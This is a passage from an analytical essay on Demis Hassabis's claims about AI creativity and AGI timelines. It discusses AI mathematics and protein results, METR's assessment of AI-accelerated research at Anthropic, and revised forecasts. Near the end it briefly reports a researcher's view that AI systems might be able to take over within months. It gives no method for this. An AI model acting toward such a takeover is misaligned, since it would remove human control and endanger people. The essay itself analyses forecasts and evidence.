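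It also takes time to learn how important a question is. Mathematicians consider Riemann's question important partly because of what they have since connected to it, and a question that an AI system posed in October 2026 cannot have a similar record by December. The lack of a famous AI conjecture is therefore only weak evidence that AI cannot produce one. A quicker test would be to have experts rank new questions from AI systems and mathematicians without knowing the source of each. The experts might misjudge some questions, but this would affect both groups.

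At the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), director Govindan Rangarajan said that ordinary training on human feedback would not produce good taste in questions, because it averages many people's preferences. He suggested apprenticing a model to one great scientist instead, and imagined a future "Terence Tao School of AI Systems". According to IISc, Hassabis agreed that students learn taste partly from their professors, but thought that both students and AI systems also have to develop it by doing experiments.

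### Choosing experiments

The idea of splitting the possibilities in half has a precise form. If an experiment has a probability p of a positive result, the average amount of information it provides, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An experiment with two possible results yields an average of 1 bit of information when both are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one is 99% likely. A researcher could find the right one among a million hypotheses with 20 experiments of the first kind, but would need about 250 of the second.

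*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

This is a remarkable result for something that Hassabis called probably the hardest thing in science for machines to imitate. It is also recent, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, the best models around the time of Davos were only about a third as efficient as the best human attempts. Hassabis's claim may have been true of the models he knew in January but no longer true of the best models by October.

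People set the goals for these tasks, however, and a computer could run each experiment and measure the result. Choosing well among possible experiments is also different from thinking of a new hypothesis. The calculation with a million hypotheses works only if the list includes the right one, and a list made in 1900 would not have included relativity.

### Discoveries in the laboratory

OpenAI's work on proteins supports Hassabis's view that natural science is harder to automate than mathematics, but also shows that the difficulty is manageable. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

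About 11% of the protein designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). That rate is useful because a laboratory can make many proteins and keep the ones that work, whereas a proof with an 11% chance of being correct would be of little use. If each design independently had an 11% chance, 20 designs would include at least one success about 90% of the time. These proteins did not exist before, so making them is more than interpolation. But people chose the targets, and making a protein that attaches to one does not amount to developing a new theory of biology.

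In a few cases, AI has proposed a hypothesis that laboratory experiments then confirmed. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (2025), from Google and Yale University, describes one. Their model, C2S-Scale, predicted how more than 4,000 drugs would affect cells. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only alongside a low level of interferon, a protein that cells use as an alarm signal. Experiments on human cells confirmed this, and the combination increased this visibility by about 50%. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this effect.

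This counts as a new hypothesis under most definitions. But by Hassabis's standard it is probably a good answer, because the researchers asked for a drug that worked only under those conditions, and the model searched a list for one.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test of Google's AI co-scientist. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer in the laboratory but had not yet published it. The system's highest-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses.

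This is almost a small Einstein test, because unpublished results provide a natural cut-off without anyone having to train a new model on old books. It had similar weaknesses. Penadés's team supplied the question, and New Scientist reported that the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the answer. Laboratories could repeat the test with hundreds of unpublished results, including surprising ones, and ask the system only for the most important unanswered question in the field.

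### Whether Hassabis has moved the bar

The results of 2026 overturn part of what Hassabis said in January. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that solving Erdős problems was "far, far" from true invention. His assessment was reasonable at the time, because many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by then were fairly minor. It no longer fits systems that disprove one of Erdős's best-known conjectures or, in Moshkovitz's view, invent a completely new construction. AI can now produce important new ideas in mathematics, at least when it has a clear problem to solve.

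His narrower claim, that posing important questions is harder for AI than answering them, has held up. People posed all the famous problems that AI has solved, and experts do not seem to consider any AI conjecture or theory comparable to them. No AI system has passed the Einstein test either, although nobody has tried it on a really capable one.

One could object that people redefine creativity whenever a machine achieves it. Many once thought that playing Go well required human intuition. After AlphaGo, they could say that a great move was only extrapolation, and if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, they could say that a great proof is only an answer. The moderator at the Indian Institute of Science admitted that he had changed his own criteria for AGI in this way. Hassabis replied that his own definition had never changed.

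The record mostly supports him. By 2022 he was already saying that AI would deserve the credit for a Nobel Prize only if it came up with the conjecture itself, and that until then it was a tool like Galileo's telescope. In 2025, more than a year before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, he said that solving one would be easier than posing a deep problem. He also told Kantrowitz that solving a problem like protein folding, the work that won him a Nobel Prize, was not enough. Later versions of the Einstein test are easier in one respect, because they no longer require a system to find both theories.

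He has been less consistent about move 37. In 2022 he used it as an example of extrapolation, which he ranked below true invention, but in 2025 he told Fridman that he would look for "lighthouse moments like the Move 37" as signs of AGI. His examples of such moments were a new theory of physics and a new game, so he may only have meant moments as memorable as move 37.

Hassabis's standard for creativity could be wrong even if it has not changed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, and few mathematicians would say that proving it took less creativity than stating it. If posing a problem always ranks above solving it, much of the best work in mathematics falls below Hassabis's highest level, and an AI system could produce work of the same quality that he would not count as truly creative.

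## Measured progress, forecasts and Hassabis's later statements

In October 2026 Hassabis still defined AGI as he had in January, but he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years, down from the five to ten he had given in Davos.

### How his date moved

In April Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the largest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). Money can fix a shortage of computing power, which makes it a different obstacle from a missing idea. But the shortage also slows the search for new ideas, since researchers need the same chips to test them.

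McDowell (2026) published the transcript of a talk at Stanford in June. Hassabis had closed a Google event that week by saying that people would one day realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He explained to the Stanford audience that the singularity was the era around the arrival of AGI. He thought AGI was "only a few years away", in about 2030, give or take a year. (The machine-made transcript prints the date as "20, 30".)

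In the Wall Street Journal interview with Ben Cohen, published in October, Hassabis said that AGI could arrive in two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five, and that his forecasts kept moving closer (InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026)). Two to three years from the interview is late 2028 to late 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) also gives 2028 or 2029.

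Compared with the "five to ten years" he gave in January, the early end of his range is a little over two years earlier and the late end about six years earlier. The change is smaller when measured from his other January forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The new range is very narrow for someone who had thought that AGI probably needed one or two more breakthroughs, because nobody can predict a breakthrough to within a year. His "plus or minus a year" is open to the same complaint he made at Stanford about some of his peers, that they were "way too certain" in public.

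He gave only a general reason for the change. He said at Stanford that agents and tool use had become useful during the year, and that several things, which he did not name, had arrived sooner than he expected.

### Which gaps he still named

In April he told Y Combinator that he still considered the ways of giving models a memory to be "duct tape". In June he told Semafor in Cannes that he doubted text and code alone would be enough. At Stanford he said that the leading labs could see "what extra things are needed" and were working on them, though he did not list them. His statement there sounds more like a programme of work than his January remark that nobody had cracked continual learning.

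According to InternetUA's account of the October interview, Hassabis thought AGI would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and coming up with original ideas. These requirements correspond to the jaggedness and lack of creativity he had described in Davos. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he also proposed the Einstein test again. These accounts don't mention world models or continual learning, but a newspaper interview for general readers is unlikely to include a full technical list, so the omission doesn't show that he thought developers had solved them.

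Hassabis made a new point about language at Stanford, saying that the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers worked for language, and that a system could learn it from the internet "without having to act in the world". He suggested two explanations. Language may contain more information about the physical world than linguists had thought. Some understanding may also come from the people who rate a model's answers during training, because their judgements reflect their experience of the real world.

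He called this second channel "very low bandwidth", and simple arithmetic supports him. A yes-or-no judgement contains at most one bit, so a million of them contain at most 125 kilobytes, which the optic nerve carries in about a sixteenth of a second by LeCun's figures. But a few bits may still help a lot, because a rating can correct something the model has already partly learned from text, such as whether a glass usually survives a fall onto carpet.

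These remarks slightly weaken the case for world models. If language turned out not to require acting in the world, other abilities may not require it either. Hassabis did not draw that conclusion, and catching a falling glass, for example, depends much more on physical detail than conversation does.

### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

On the Davos panel, Hassabis said researchers would need to work out world models and continual learning if self-improvement did not succeed by itself. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the best evidence yet of how far self-improvement has progressed.

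METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

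The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. Percentages are hard to combine directly, because a gain of five points means little on an easy test and a lot on a hard one. Indexes of this kind usually assume that a model of capability C will score about

1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, and then find the values of C and D that best fit all the results. A rise of one unit in capability takes a model from 50% to 73% on one test, and from 88% to 95% on an easier one. At the top of the scale, the same rise takes it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, where a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it. METR warned that models were approaching the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's tests.

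The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how hard the tests are, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would favour the smaller number, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true value were nearer 1.3 or 3.

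In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that unreleased internal models rule out the view that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. One could still argue for that view from the public models alone, so outsiders can't see the acceleration clearly by testing the products they can buy.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, it would add about 0.7, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

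### The redacted evidence

Readers cannot check the most important steps of this argument. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration.

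The full evidence would not settle the matter either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR accepted no payment, but disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

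The findings don't read like advertising, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a reason to make its progress look fast. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its separate threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

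Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits the condition "on well-specified tasks", which matters because Hassabis had said in Davos that AI improves fastest where a program can check the answer, and AECI consists mostly of tests of that kind. The index could rise twice as fast without any progress in continual learning, because a model that retains nothing from one day to the next can still get full marks on a mathematics test.

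METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life" and expected that such contributions might come soon. So LLMs were greatly speeding up the people who might find a missing breakthrough, but not yet finding breakthroughs in model training on their own.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

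In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She reasons roughly as follows.

1. Models improve for two reasons. Developers use more computing power, and they find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. If AI affects only the algorithms, these must improve by more than twice the old rate for the total to double. With a share c of the old progress coming from computing power, the necessary factor is (2 − c) / (1 − c). It is 3 if c is one half and 2.5 if c is one third.
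2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 for the algorithms, to allow for uncertainty, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as effective.
3. Researchers then use up the easy discoveries sooner, and need still more labour to keep up the same pace. This brings the estimate to about 10.

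Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and the squaring in the second step turns a small error in the assumptions into a large error in the result. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, a threefold improvement would require about 5 times the labour instead of 9.

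The result is also hard to fit with the simplest objection to Amodei's argument, that progress can at most double if AI speeds up only half of the work. A measured doubling would mean that Anthropic had already reached that limit. The limit is probably less rigid, because faster researchers can choose better experiments and get more from the same chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

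But the capabilities Hassabis says are missing may have their own bottlenecks. Researchers would need six months to find out whether a model still improves in its sixth month at an accounting firm, however quickly they think. They could simulate an office faster than real time, but they would then have to show that learning in the simulation carried over to a real one. Physical tests involving dishwashers and wine glasses are no easier to speed up. AI can probably shorten the search for a continual learning method more than it can shorten the testing.

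### What the forecasters are predicting

Several forecasters changed their dates within days of METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project, a research group, is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. By August the group had moved its dates earlier again, but only slightly, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

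The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

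They used six methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves gave mid 2028. The group's main model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's figure, gave February 2027. Most of the other estimates fell within 2027.

The six methods rely largely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own work, so an error in either would move several of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest single source of evidence. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes.

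In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They responded mainly by asking what was wrong with the model, but such an unlikely measurement also deserves some doubt, especially when they say they would not be surprised by a much lower number. If the true overall acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

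The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier, he had expected to wait a decade or two for AGI, mainly because models could not learn on the job. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thought that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

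These dates look similar but are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human ones alone | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
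| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

A superhuman AI researcher could fall well short of Hassabis's AGI. It would not need to fold a shirt, invent a genre of art or find a new theory of gravity. It might not need to keep learning in the way Hassabis wants, if keeping good notes is enough for AI research. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks comes closer to his definition, but Lifland and colleagues also describe this stage as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which does not include physical skills such as an athlete's.

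The AI Futures Project's dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. The group wants companies to pause. Hassabis said at Stanford that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the particle physics laboratory, even if it came ten years later. AGI could therefore arrive later than forecast because the technology was harder than expected or because people chose to wait, and only the first would show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

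### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

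Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI did so in September 2026. He had given it a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027.

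One of his mistakes explains why such forecasts tend to be too low. Someone who sees the score on a hard test rise from 2% to 4% and expects the same gain each year will predict 6% and then 8%. But if capability grows steadily, the score may double each year, to 8% and then 16%. A test can therefore seem nearly impossible for years and then be solved within months, much as the robot tasks were in 2026.

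*AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts, although it mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities it forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the group behind the scenario later raised this to about 75%. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that AI's current effect on the speed of research is about five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be right, because the first covers measures such as test scores and revenue, while the second covers how much AI contributes to further progress.

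This record is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't cover the abilities most relevant to Hassabis's argument. Todd's examples are mostly about test scores, revenue and mathematics, and none is a forecast of whether a model would keep learning for a year or ask a question that mathematicians later consider important. People underestimated AI where progress was easy to measure, but they may not have underestimated it where hardly anyone was measuring. Todd also thinks that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

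### Why both claims can be true

"LLMs alone will not be AGI" and "LLMs will soon lead to AGI" can both be true, because the first is about what the finished system contains and the second is about how people get there. For example, a team of LLM agents might find a way in 2027 for a network to keep learning without forgetting, and their developers might use it in 2028 to build a system with all human cognitive abilities. LLMs would then have led to AGI within two years, even though an LLM alone would not have been enough.

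In January, Hassabis thought AGI probably needed more than scaling, and in October he thought it was two to three years away. He seems to hold roughly this combination of views. Amodei could agree with nearly all of it, because he argued in Davos that faster research would soon supply whatever was missing.

An early date for AGI is therefore only weak evidence that LLMs are sufficient. Suppose there is an even chance that they are, close to what Hassabis reportedly thought in January about transformers. Suppose also that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 with a probability of 60% if LLMs are sufficient and 40% if it needs a new method. If AGI then does arrive by that date, the chance that LLMs were sufficient rises only from 50% to

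(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

Learning more than that would require looking at how the system worked. The more AI speeds up research, the closer the 60% and the 40% should be, because a missing method would cause less delay.

Hassabis's claim that LLMs cannot reach AGI alone does not show that AGI is far off. Companies planning their hiring and governments planning their laws would have plenty of time only if the missing methods were slow to find, and METR's estimate suggests that the search is speeding up, at least where a computer can test the results.
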